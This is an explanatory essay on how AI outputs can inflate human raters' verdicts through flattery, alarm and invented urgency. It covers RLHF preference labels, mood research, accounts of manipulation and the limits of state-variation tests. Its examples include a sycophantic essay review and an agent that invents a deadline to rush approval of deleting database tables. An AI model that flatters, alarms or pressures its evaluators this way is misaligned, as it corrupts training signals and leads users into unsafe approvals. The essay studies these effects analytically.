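# How AI outputs sway their human evaluators through flattery, alarm and urgency

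## How an output can change the person judging it

Developers use people's judgements of AI outputs to train models, rank them and decide which ones to release. These judgements depend both on the output and on the evaluator's state of mind, such as whether they are cheerful or irritable, calm or frightened, patient or rushed. Reading the output can change that state of mind, so praise, alarm or a claimed deadline can raise an output's score. Nobody can tell from the score alone that this has happened.

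Suppose a student asks an AI model to review an essay on the crash of 1929. The review opens by calling the argument unusually mature and the prose a pleasure to read, then suggests two better transitions. It misses that the essay's central table mixes inflation-adjusted and unadjusted figures, which invalidates the conclusion. When the interface asks for a score, the student, now in a better mood, gives the review five out of five. A review that pointed out the error in its first line and offered no compliments might have got a three.

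Fear can also sway an evaluator. Suppose someone compares two AI-written reports on the same home network log. One warns that an intruder may already be inside, while the other correctly explains that a printer has been looking for updates. The first report frightens the reader, and it feels like the more serious work. Urgency can have a similar effect. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out actions on a computer) asks for permission to delete some old database tables "before the window closes", although there is no deadline. The person feels rushed and reads only half the command before approving it.

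A *rater* is anyone who judges an AI output, and a *verdict* is the judgment they record: a score, a choice between two outputs, a thumbs-up or an approval. *Flattery* is praise or validation of the rater that the facts do not warrant. It is one form of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise its user at the expense of accuracy. *False urgency* is a claim of time pressure or scarcity that the facts do not support.

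### Where the verdicts go

Much training relies on comparisons. A rater reads two outputs for the same prompt and records which is better, creating a *preference label*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its title method, RLHF, in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect preference labels and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

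The reward model gives each output a number, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two numbers into the predicted chance that a rater picks one output over the other. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of one means a chance of about 73 per cent that the rater picks the higher-scoring output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that fitting this model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. The procedure relies on the raters to notice that the student's table is wrong, so if they miss the error, neither the labels nor the reward model will reflect it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, because people produce them under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and may reward confidence even when the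 answer is wrong.

Human labels matter less than they did. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a larger set of methods, which now includes training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Labels can also come from other AI models. But developers still collect human labels. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and the company's system card for the slightly older Opus 4.8, in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, mentions workers who help improve models through "preference selection".

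Ordinary users also judge outputs. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. Favourable results from a small trial with users also helped to persuade OpenAI to release the update. The company began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. On public ranking sites, visitors vote between two answers, and the sites use the votes to rank models. When a user approves an agent's action, such as deleting database tables, the approval takes effect at once, whether or not it is ever used for training.

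### The rater's state

*Rater state* is the rater's mood, arousal, sense of time pressure and attention at the moment of judging. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) distinguish it from identity, beliefs and cultural background, which most research on raters has studied and which change slowly if at all. They are concerned that the same person may judge differently under different conditions.

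Psychologists describe a feeling partly by its *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its *arousal*, how activated the person is. Contentment is pleasant and low in arousal; alarm is unpleasant and high. Feelings also differ in where they come from. An *incidental* feeling has a source unrelated to the thing judged, such as the weather or a quarrel at breakfast. An *integral* feeling comes from the thing judged. When reading the output under judgment changes the rater's state, that is an *output-induced state change*, and the student's pleasure is an example. It would be convenient if incidental feelings were always contamination and integral ones always evidence. The student's pleasure is integral, though, and it has no bearing on the table. (Some reactions do belong in a verdict. A condolence letter ought to move its reader.)

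An output can affect the verdict in two ways. Its content gives the rater reasons, such as that the suggested transitions are good or that the printer explanation fits the log. It also changes the state in which the rater weighs those reasons. A single sentence can do both. "Your prose is clear" may be true and useful to know, and it is also nice to hear. The part of an output's effect on the verdict that passes through the rater's state is its *state-mediated effect*, and most of the difficulty lies in separating that part from the rest.

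Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the dependence on state into the Bradley–Terry formula. Let r(x, y | s) be the score that a rater in state s implicitly gives to output y for prompt x. The chance that this rater prefers y to a rival y′ is then

σ( r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s) ),

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns a gap into a probability. Training fits the reward model to the average of these chances over whatever states the raters happened to be in.

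In an invented example of this averaging, half of all raters are calm and half are pleased. Calm raters favour the blunt, accurate review by a gap of 1, so 73 per cent of them choose it, while pleased raters split evenly. Overall, about 62 per cent of raters choose the blunt review. A reward model that matches this average will put the blunt review ahead by roughly 0.47 instead of 1, and more labels from the same mixture of raters will only estimate the 0.47 more precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that moods which scatter around a stable preference tend to average out like noise, while a persistent shift in one direction remains. Their paper presents a hypothesis about strain in annotation work and has no data, so it explains how a bias could survive averaging but doesn't show that this has happened.

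### From state to verdict

The best-known account of how feelings affect evaluations is the affect-as-information hypothesis of the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. In their account, people evaluating something implicitly ask themselves how they feel about it. They consult whatever feeling is present, so they may mistake a feeling with another cause for a response to what they are evaluating.

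The original experiments appeared in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, and Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, retell how they ran them. In one, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and described a happy or a sad event from their lives in detail, then answered questions about how satisfied they were with life in general. Some had heard beforehand that the room made people tense and depressed, others that it made people elated. Sadness dragged down life satisfaction much less when the participants could blame the room for it. In the other experiment, with 84 participants, interviewers telephoned students on sunny or rainy days. People were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, except when the caller had first asked, as an aside, how the weather was. In both experiments the trick of pointing to another cause made a difference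 only to people in low moods. (The replication record of such incidental mood effects is mixed, and a critical review at Replication Index calls the evidence behind a later chapter on well-being judgments weak and biased.)

In the essay review, the compliment would please the student, who would still feel pleased when the score box appeared. When judging how good the review was, the student would consult that feeling and count it in the review's favour. A reminder that the feeling came from the rain prevented this in the telephone study, because rain plainly has nothing to do with the quality of one's life. The student can't dismiss the feeling in the same way, because it did come from the review and nothing marks it as irrelevant. Schwarz and Clore add that specific emotions, such as anger, come with a known source and so affect judgments of other things less readily. That protects a rater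 who arrives angry about a parking ticket, but it offers little protection when the same text is both the source of the emotion and the target of the judgment. All this is extrapolation, since the people in the 1983 study were judging their own lives and had not been flattered.

A change in the rater's state can also affect how much of the output they examine. A deadline, real or claimed, makes them more reluctant to keep checking, and alarm can pull their attention towards the threat and away from the evidence for it. The rater then stops early, misses any errors in the unexamined part, and judges the output by what shows at a glance, such as a confident tone.

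Pleasant feelings may have this effect too. Schwarz and Clore recount an experiment by Herbert Bless and colleagues, who put people in a happy or sad mood and gave them strong or weak arguments to read. The sad participants worked through the arguments and the happy ones did not, although the team had expected sadness to interfere with careful reading. Schwarz later proposed that a good mood signals that the situation is benign and needs no close attention. If so, reading a compliment just before checking a table could make an evaluator check it less carefully. The experiment also makes the effect of alarm harder to predict, because the unpleasant mood went with more careful reading. But sadness is usually low in arousal and alarm is high, so findings about sadness are a poor guide to the effects of alarm.

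There is better evidence on what happens as a reviewer's attention runs down. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, though they reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify handing approvals to an automatic check, and the study tested repetition, not urgency. Still, the drop is consistent with verdicts depending on how much attention the reviewer has left. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, likewise suggests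 that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Praise can also change the rater's opinion of its source. Before the mood experiments, Clore had studied attraction between people with Donn Byrne. Their model held that people like those who reward them, and that feeling good in someone's company is enough to produce liking, even if that person did not cause the feeling. Other researchers tested the idea by showing people happy and sad films, or by making them work in a hot and crowded room. Clore was left wondering why, if the model was right, people do not all fall in love with whoever pays them. With an AI assistant, the compliment pleases the user, who connects the pleasure with the assistant, grows fond of it and gives it the benefit of the doubt when it makes an odd claim. The user might be just as charitable toward next week's output,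 even if it contains no praise, whereas an effect that depends on consulting a present feeling should fade as the feeling does.

Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and trusted the model more. Liking for the source could explain this, but the other mechanisms could explain it about as well. People also seem to accept only so much flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged replies ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic, and in most conditions they perceived less warmth once the replies became openly sycophantic. Perceived warmth rose again at the extreme only for conflicts in personal relationships. Raters who recognise flattery may discount it, much as the students on the telephone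 discounted the rain.

### Testing a verdict without an answer key

Most of what people ask AI systems to write has no answer key. Nobody can look up the correct score for a review of an essay on 1929, for example, so nobody can directly measure how far off a pleased rater's score is. Testers can instead use an *invariance test*, in which they change something that should not affect the verdict, keep everything else the same, and check whether the verdict changes.

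Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran a test of this sort with AI models as reviewers. The models commented on arguments, mathematical work and poems, sometimes after the user had added a remark about the piece. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the remark had made the comments more positive, which didn't require anyone to decide whether the poems were good. If a reviewer ignored the remarks, its comments would be judged more positive in about 50 per cent of the untied comparisons. For an assistant with no special instructions, the figure was 94.7 per cent when the user claimed to really like the piece, 79.5 per cent when the user claimed to have written it, and 2.2 per cent when the user claimed to really dislike it.

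The same idea applies to human raters. In a *state-variation test*, researchers put raters in different states by outside means, such as a film or a countdown clock, then show them the same output and compare their verdicts. Whatever the right score for the essay review is, it should not depend on the rater's state. The test also bears on an assumption that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk find in standard RLHF practice, that each label is a noisy sample of one stable preference. If the verdicts differ between groups by more than chance, at least one group has strayed from the right score, though the test does not identify which. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a rater who gives every review a five would also pass.

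The method works only if the tester can change the rater's state while keeping the output fixed. Schwarz and Clore could compare sunny days with rainy ones because the weather had nothing to do with the questions their interviewers asked. With the flattering review, the state s in the formula depends partly on the output y. Raters who arrive cheerful and raters who arrive glum both read that their argument is unusually mature, and both may be happier by the end of the first paragraph. If their scores then agree, it could mean either that mood played no part in the verdict or that the review put them all in the same mood.

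## When an emotional reaction belongs in a judgment

Some outputs should provoke an emotional reaction in the people who judge them. Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks an AI model whether they can add ibuprofen for a headache. The answer should alarm them, because the combination can cause serious bleeding, and if their alarm leads them to rate the answer highly, that rating is appropriate. The same warning about two drugs that are safe together would cause the same fear and might get the same rating, but the rating would be a mistake.

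Praise and urgency can affect a rater in the same way whether or not the facts justify them. A review can call an argument unusually mature when it is, or when its central table is wrong. An agent can ask for approval before a maintenance window closes at six, whether or not that window exists. Because the words and the rater's feelings can be identical in the justified and unjustified cases, measuring the rater's pulse, mood or hurry can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires a view about when influence is manipulative, and philosophers disagree about that.

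### Accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough groups, which treat it as trickery, as bypassing reason, or as pressure.

Robert Noggle's account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In 1996 Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and that to manipulate people is to try to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something that matters little to the choice. Noggle calls the result a "faulty mental state". Fear of a harmless combination of drugs, pride in a broken essay and hurry before an imaginary deadline are all faulty, so the account divides all three pairs in the right place. The norm for attention complicates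 this, because a true statement can also make attention fall short. If an agent mentions a real deadline in every line of its request, the user may focus on the deadline and skim the command.

Philosophers who favour this approach disagree about whose standard decides that a state is faulty. Claudia Mills holds that manipulators must know that the reasons they offer are bad, while Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard. Suppose a model has learned a false drug interaction from its training data and warns a user about it. The user's fear is faulty by an objective standard, but the warning is an honest error by Mills's. Her standard is useful here only if a model can know that a reason is bad.

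Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A false warning fits this definition because its target does not know it is false. But deserved praise can fit too, if the student does not notice that it raises the score they give. The definition also does not easily cover nagging and guilt trips, which people usually recognise as they happen.

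The student and the hurried user still think about what they are doing, only less well, so their reason isn't literally "bypassed", as people imagine subliminal advertising would do. Several philosophers therefore describe manipulation as making deliberation worse. Moti Gorin calls it influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and Massimo Renzo includes cases in which people do the right thing for the wrong reason. The true drug warning is clearly not manipulation in this sense, because a frightened patient who stops to read about bleeding is deliberating better than one who skims a list of side effects. A real deadline cuts deliberation short, but unlike an invented one, it is also a reason to be quick.

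Gorin's idea and Noggle's norms give different results for some deserved praise. A model that calls every essay unusually mature will occasionally be right. When it is, the student has a true belief and suitable pride, so neither state is faulty, but the praise had no connection with the essay. Renzo's point also applies to ratings. Someone who gives a good review a five because it was pleasant gives the right score for the wrong reason, and a reward model trained on many such scores could learn to predict pleasantness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, these accounts still have to specify which reasons count. For example, a deadline gives the user a practical reason to decide soon, but no reason to think that the command is safe.

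Pressure accounts place manipulation between persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who remains unconvinced about a drug but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. Of the three pairs, only the deadlines resemble this case, and a real deadline creates as much pressure as an invented one. In 2025 Noggle tried to unite pressure and trickery by arguing that both work through mistakes. Under pressure, the mistake is to act against one's better judgment. A user who thinks "I should read this properly" and clicks approve anyway has made that mistake, whether or not the deadline is real.

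Most of these definitions assume that somebody intends the influence, which makes them hard to apply to AI. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a platform's interface and keeps whichever ones increase some behaviour, such as buying a product. It could end up with tricks that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them. Training on ratings is similar, since it favours whatever raters reward. Some philosophers would drop the requirement of intent, while others would call such effects "manipulation-like". Michael Klenk proposes that manipulation is influencing people without caring whether the influence gives them good reasons. Anyone who only wants accurate ratings doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a false deadline distorts the rating whether or not anyone meant it to.

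### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. *Process harm* is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide, and by the paper's definition all manipulation causes it. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the manipulation changes what the person believes or does and the change is bad for them.

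An invented deadline that gets someone to install a security update they needed does process harm without outcome harm. A truthful warning that manipulates no one can do roughly the reverse. If it frightens a patient into stopping warfarin altogether, the patient risks a blood clot. Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, because tricking people for their own good still seems objectionable. The law can be narrower. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

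A definition of outcome harm based only on the target's interests works poorly for ratings. A paid annotator who scores an output higher because they enjoyed a compliment in it loses nothing. Any harm from the inflated score comes later, to people who use a model trained on it.

### Feelings that fit the facts

An emotion is *fitting* when the situation is as the emotion presents it, and *unfitting* when it is not. Fear fits danger, and pride fits an achievement. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) object to research on language that treats any appeal to emotion as a fallacy. They argue that people can have sufficient reasons for an emotion, as someone in a burning house has for fear. Similarly, graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body do not seem manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new.

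The stricter view has some merit, because vivid writing can make a claim feel better supported than it is. But an output with the emotion removed also affects how its reader feels. If the model had listed the risk of bleeding between dry mouth and drowsiness, the patient would have stayed calm despite having reason to worry.

An emotion can fit the facts and still distort a verdict. Suppose the review rightly praises the student's argument as unusually mature, but the rest of it consists of useless suggestions. The student's pride is justified, yet it raises the score of a bad review. Counting only emotions that fit the facts would therefore exclude reactions to the false drug warning and the invented deadline, but it would not prevent this error.

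A second criterion is whether the emotion bears on the question the rater is answering. This excludes pride in one's essay when the question is whether the suggestions are useful, but allows fear of bleeding when the question is whether a warning was worth giving. Fear caused by a false alarm can also meet this criterion. When a report on a home network log wrongly warns of an intruder, the reader's fear concerns exactly what the report is supposed to assess. Which emotions are relevant also depends on the wording of the question. "Are these suggestions correct?" excludes much more than "Which reply do you prefer?", since a nervous beginner answering the second question may reasonably count encouragement as part of a good reply.

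Requiring an emotion to be both fitting and relevant addresses the cases of the pride and the imaginary intruder, but not distraction. A patient may be so preoccupied with a real drug interaction that they miss a wrong dose two lines down.

The third criterion is whether the verdict would survive calm reflection after someone had told the rater which technique was at work. It resembles the definition of rational persuasion that Akbulut and colleagues use, on which people are persuaded only if the evidence withstands their scrutiny. It would catch many flattered raters, but not the student who does not know that a table can't mix inflation-adjusted and unadjusted figures. Told that praise raises scores and given a quiet afternoon to reconsider, that student may still award a five. The criterion can also reject a sound verdict. A patient who learns that the model chose its words to frighten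 may discount a warning that was true. (And where a deadline is real, calm reflection may outlast it.)

### What developers tell their models

Much of what developers write on this subject concerns honesty and flattery. OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, forbid the models to mislead people, even with white lies meant to make someone feel better (OpenAI, 2025, October version). In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive it. The model may not promise that she will, because that would be a lie to reduce the user's anxiety. A knowingly false alarm or an invented deadline would break the same rule.

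Under OpenAI's separate rule on flattery, a model that a user asks for criticism should act as a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI illustrates this with a haiku about fast food in a hotel room. The acceptable reply praises the haiku's specific details but also mentions that it lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern, while the unacceptable reply only praises it. This rule and the one on lying are defaults that developers and users can override with explicit instructions.

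Other parts of the document deal with influence more directly. Models must not escalate emotional closeness on their own initiative, for instance by telling a lonely user that their conversations make the model happy. When models ask someone to confirm a sensitive or irreversible action, they should say what information the action will send and to whom, which at least gives a hurried user something specific to check. A model must also never steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and OpenAI names psychological manipulation as one form of steering. That rule may not cover a model that praises people because raters rewarded praise, since such a model may have no agenda. Deserved praise seems to break none of these rules, even when it raises the score of a weak review.

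OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on August 18, 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include ones about teenagers, false premises and clarity about a model's abilities, but not flattery or manipulation. The notes also list a March 2026 product change that reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which play on curiosity. In a post about the Model Spec that month, OpenAI called it a target and said its models did not yet follow it perfectly.

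Microsoft's *Responsible AI* design guidance objects to sycophantic language because of its effect on the reader: it "creates false familiarity and inflates trust". By that reasoning, even a true compliment could be a problem.

### Without an answer key

Applying any of the three criteria requires knowing more than how the rater felt, and how much more depends on the case. A tester can check a maintenance schedule to see whether a deadline exists, or look up a drug interaction in a reference work. The tester can't look up whether a student essay is unusually mature, but could make one aspect of a copy worse and see whether the model praises it less. If it doesn't, the praise didn't depend on that aspect of quality, though the test doesn't show how much praise the original deserved.

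The rater's verdict is harder to check than the model's claims. Suppose that adding praise to a review raises its average score from 3.9 to 4.6 (invented figures), and testers show that the whole increase came from a change in the raters' mood. They still wouldn't know the right score, because the praise may have inflated the higher one, or the blunter version may have annoyed raters into marking a good review down.

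A developer in this position may judge a verdict to be manipulated just because it seems unreasonable. The writer Sarah Skwire suggested that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller did something similar in their book on manipulative marketing, calling certain sales practices manipulative because they found the customers' choices irrational. A developer who thinks warm replies waste words could likewise attribute every preference for warmth to flattery and throw out the labels, including those from raters who had good reasons for wanting a kinder reply.

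The developer also cannot assume that calm raters are always right. A calm reader is probably the better judge of the essay review, but a patient who is entirely calm after reading the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen may not have understood it.

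## What varying the rater's state from outside can detect

A tester who suspects that a flattering essay review earns part of its score by putting raters in a good mood might run a state-variation test in which half the raters watch a short comedy first. This would show whether cheerful raters give higher scores. It wouldn't show whether the review raises its own score by improving raters' mood, because both groups read the review.

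### Two sources of mood

A small model makes the difference precise. It is an invented illustration with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and real raters are surely messier. Let

verdict = Q + b·S,

where Q is the score the output would get for its quality alone, S is the rater's mood (zero is neutral), and b is the number of points that each unit of good mood adds. The mood comes from two places:

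S = E + g.

E is the part the tester sets from outside, for instance with the comedy, and g is the part that reading the output adds.

When the tester raises E by one unit and leaves the output alone, Q and g don't change and the verdict rises by b. The test therefore estimates b, how strongly mood affects the verdict. The tester was worried about b·g, the number of points the output gains by cheering up its reader. Because the test doesn't measure g, how much the output lifts the reader's mood, it can't determine the size of that gain.

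For example, a plain review of an essay might have a quality of 6 and no effect on mood. A flattering review of the same essay might have a quality of 5 but add 2 units of good mood, each worth 0.8 points.

| Condition | Plain review | Flattering review |
|---|---|---|
| No comedy (E = 0) | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Comedy (E = 1) | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Comedy, if mood cannot rise above 2 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Mood held at zero | 6.0 | 5.0 |

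The comedy adds 0.8 to both reviews' scores, so the worse review wins by 0.6 with or without it. The ranking still depends on mood, because the plain review wins by 1 point when mood stays at zero. A tester who only checks whether the comedy changes the ranking will miss this and may conclude that the ranking reflects quality. The gap between the two scores is (5 − 6) + 0.8 × (2 − 0), which does not include E, so a funnier film or more raters would not change the result.

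The tester who looks at the scores as well as the ranking learns that these raters' scores change with their mood, which is a reason to worry about the whole evaluation. But the tester can't conclude from this that the flattering review is the problem, because the plain review's score changed by exactly as much.

### When the output has already done the work

If a rater's mood can't rise above 2, the flattering review brings everyone to that limit by itself, and the comedy can't raise their mood further. Its score stays at 6.6 in both groups, while the plain review climbs from 6.0 to 6.8 and overtakes it. This time the ranking flips, so the tester can see that something is wrong. But the tester would naturally conclude, wrongly, that people judge the flattering review on its merits whatever their mood, and that only the plain review's score depends on mood. A developer who discarded outputs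 with unstable scores would therefore keep the flattering review and lose the plain one, which is better.

Something like this may have happened in a study of advertising. Gorn, Pham and Sin (2001), in *When Arousal Influences Ad Evaluation and Valence Does Not (and Vice Versa)*, had 80 business students listen to five minutes of music. Some heard Mozart, and the others heard an Indian classical piece that earlier listeners had found just as arousing but much less pleasant. Each student then went to another room for a supposedly unrelated study and looked for 40 seconds at an advertisement for a fictitious insurance company. The advertisement had two versions, identical except that one pictured a smiling family and the other a couple out walking, seen from farther away.

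Students who saw the couple advertisement rated it 3.66 out of 7 after the pleasant music and 3.16 after the unpleasant music. Students who saw the family advertisement rated it 3.64 and 3.84, a difference well within chance. Only the couple advertisement fails a state-variation test.

After the unpleasant music, the advertisement with the smiling family scored 0.68 points higher than the one with the couple, but after Mozart it scored no higher. There may be a limit to how far mood can rise, so that a cheerful picture does little for people whom the music has already cheered up. Gorn and colleagues take a similar explanation from earlier research, that an advertisement with a strong tone of its own may erase the mood people arrived with. Another is that people have less need to consult their mood when the picture makes it clear what to feel. The study can't show which explanation is right,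 and the pattern itself is uncertain because the statistical test for a difference between the two advertisements was only marginal (p = 0.10).

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) also argue, in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of research on how incidental and integral feelings combine, that an outside mood has little effect when the thing judged itself arouses a strong feeling. Some of them had earlier found that people in a good mood gave more to charity than people in a bad mood when the recipient was unidentified, but not when the recipient had a name and a photograph.

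The review also describes evidence that people often average feelings instead of adding them up. That makes matters worse for the test. Change the model so that mood is a weighted average,

S = (1 − w)·E + w·g,

where w is the share of the rater's mood that the output controls. The comedy now moves the verdict by b(1 − w), while the output's own influence is b·w·g. With b at 0.8 and g at 2 as before, an output that controls a quarter of the rater's mood gains 0.4 points from it, and the comedy moves its score by 0.6. An output that controls three quarters gains 1.2 points, and the comedy moves its score by only 0.2. The outputs with the most influence over their raters are the ones whose scores look steadiest.

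Contrast complicates this further. Västfjäll and colleagues cite an experiment in which people enjoyed funny film clips more after an upsetting film than after a pleasant one. Similarly, a rater who has just watched a good comedy might find a compliment about transitions flat. The comedy would then both raise E and lower g, and if the two changes cancelled out, both groups would give the flattering review the same score even though mood strongly affected that score.

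### When the rater stops checking

Flattery in the model adds points directly. Alarm can work differently, by making the rater less likely to find what is wrong, so it needs a model of its own (also invented). Suppose the report that warns of an intruder on a home network has a serious flaw. A rater who misses the flaw gives the report 8, and a rater who spots it gives 5. If p is the chance of spotting it, the average score is

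8 − 3p.

Calm raters spot the flaw 80 per cent of the time, so their average rating is 5.6. Agitated raters spot it 40 per cent of the time, so their average rating is 6.8.

Suppose a tester calms half the raters with quiet music and agitates the other half with a loud clock. If the report were written in a neutral tone, the two groups' scores would differ by 1.2 points, and the tester would detect the effect of arousal. But the report opens by saying that someone may already be inside the network, which makes the calm raters as agitated as the rest before they record a score. Their chance of spotting the flaw drops to 40 per cent, both groups average 6.8, and the tester sees no sign that arousal affects the score.

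The agreement between the groups could also be mistaken for reliability. Two sets of people in supposedly different states examined the report separately and reached the same figure, which would usually be a reason to trust that figure.

If the raters stay partly calm after the first paragraph, the tester can detect part of the real effect. For example, if those who heard the quiet music still spotted the flaw 60 per cent of the time, their average would be 6.2, and the gap of 0.6 would be half of the real effect. The timing of any check on the raters' state therefore matters a good deal. In their first experiment, Gorn and colleagues checked the effect of the music on a separate group of 20 people, straight after they had listened to it. This is a sensible way to establish that the music works, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in mood remained once people had looked at a smiling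 family. A tester who asks about arousal before and after the report can at least tell whether a group that started calm stayed that way.

### When the test succeeds

The test does much better when the output's effect depends on the state in which the rater starts. Consider the agent that asks for permission to delete database tables "before the window closes". A relaxed user might shrug at the claim and read the whole command, while a user who is already late for a meeting panics and approves it. Outside pressure then brings out an effect that was invisible without it. (The tester also needs a version of the request with no deadline, to be sure that the panic comes from the claim and not just from the meeting.)

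Gorn and colleagues found this pattern in their second experiment. They used four pieces of music to vary pleasantness and arousal separately, and 128 students saw either the smiling family or a grim advertisement showing a distressed five-year-old who had lost a parent in a car crash. After calm music, the family advertisement scored 3.94 and the grim one 3.02. After arousing music, the scores were 4.41 and 2.85, so the gap grew from 0.92 to 1.56. Arousal from the music apparently amplified whatever the advertisement made people feel.

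The researchers think that the students mistook arousal left over from the music for a strong reaction to the advertisement. The effect was larger for statements about the student's own reaction, such as "I like the ad", than for statements about the advertisement, such as "The ad is good", which supports this explanation. The aroused students also listed as many thoughts about the advertisement as the calm ones did, which counts against the idea that they simply took in less. This is only slightly reassuring about alarmed raters, because a picture and a short text contain far less to overlook than a long technical report.

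The pleasantness of the music made no difference in this experiment. Students in a pleasant mood gave an average score of 3.49, and those in an unpleasant mood gave 3.58. A tester who had varied only pleasantness would have correctly reported that it had no visible effect on the scores, but would have missed the effect of arousal.

*An arousal-based explanation of affect dynamics*, which covers four experiments on television and print advertising, reports that the arousal an advertisement produces can sway people more when they start in a bad mood than in a good one. If AI outputs work the same way, an alarming report would sway gloomy raters more than cheerful ones, and comparing the two groups would reveal the effect. But AI outputs may not work that way. In the simple additive model, the flattering review gains 1.6 points from every rater, gloomy or cheerful, so the comparison would not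 detect the flattery's effect.

### Scores and comparisons

So far each rater has scored one output. Preference labels come from comparing outputs, where a general change in the rater's mood mostly cancels out. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so anything that adds the same amount to both doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose a rater reads the plain review and the flattering one side by side, and the compliments put them in a good mood that lasts while they consider both. The mood adds 1.6 points to each review, so the plain one scores 7.6 and the flattering one 6.6. The gap is one point, the same as it would be without the flattery. If a point on the scale equals one unit in the formula, 73 per cent of raters choose the plain review. Comparison has removed the bias, which is a good argument for collecting comparisons.

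The result is different if raters connect the pleasure to the review that caused it and think "I like this one." The flattering review's score then rises to 6.6, while the plain review's stays at 6.0. About 65 per cent of raters choose the flattering review.

Adding a comedy doesn't change this, because the comedy is unrelated to either review and the cheer it produces raises both scores equally. The flattering review wins 65 per cent of the time among raters who saw the comedy and 65 per cent among those who didn't. The tester therefore finds no dependence on mood, even though flattery has reversed the outcome in these labels. Of the ways the test can mislead, this one probably matters most for training, because it arises in the format that reward models learn from. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are likewise concerned with shifts that favour one pattern of response, because a shift common to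 both responses would cancel out of their formula.

The effect of mood cancels exactly only when mood helps both outputs equally. If it helps ambiguous outputs more than clear ones, as the first advertising experiment suggests it might, a cheerful rater will lean towards the ambiguous one. The effect of reduced checking doesn't cancel either. If the flawed network report, which scores 5.6 with calm raters and 6.8 with agitated ones, is compared with a sound report that scores 6.5 with both groups, calm raters will prefer the sound report and agitated raters the flawed one. Changing raters' arousal from outside would reveal this reversal, provided the calm raters were still calm after reading both reports.

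### A mood from a film and a mood from a compliment

All these examples use the same b for both sources of mood, which assumes that a unit of cheerfulness from a film affects the verdict as much as a unit from a compliment. Statisticians who study *causal mediation*, the way a cause produces its effect through an intermediate step, consider this a large assumption.

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, set out the problem in general terms. A treatment t (here, whether the rater gets the flattering review or the plain one) may change a *mediator* M (the rater's mood), which in turn may change an outcome Y (the score). The part of the effect that runs through the mediator is the *indirect effect*,

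Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0)).

The state-mediated, or indirect, effect is how much the score would change if the review stayed the same but the rater's mood went from M(0), the mood the plain review would produce, to M(1), the mood the flattering one would produce. The *direct effect* is everything else. In the example with the two reviews, the indirect effect is +1.6 and the direct effect is −1 because the flattering review is worse, so the flattering review wins by 0.6.

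To use the formula for the indirect effect, a tester would need the score a rater would give after reading the flattering review but in the mood the plain one would have left them in. Nobody can observe that score, because reading the flattering review also puts the rater in the mood it produces.

An experimenter can also set the rater's mood directly. Imai and colleagues show that using this to learn how the treatment works requires a *consistency assumption*: a person must give the same verdict in a given state whether the state arose naturally or the experimenter imposed it. If that is false, the experiment still shows what imposing the state does, but it shows nothing about how the treatment works.

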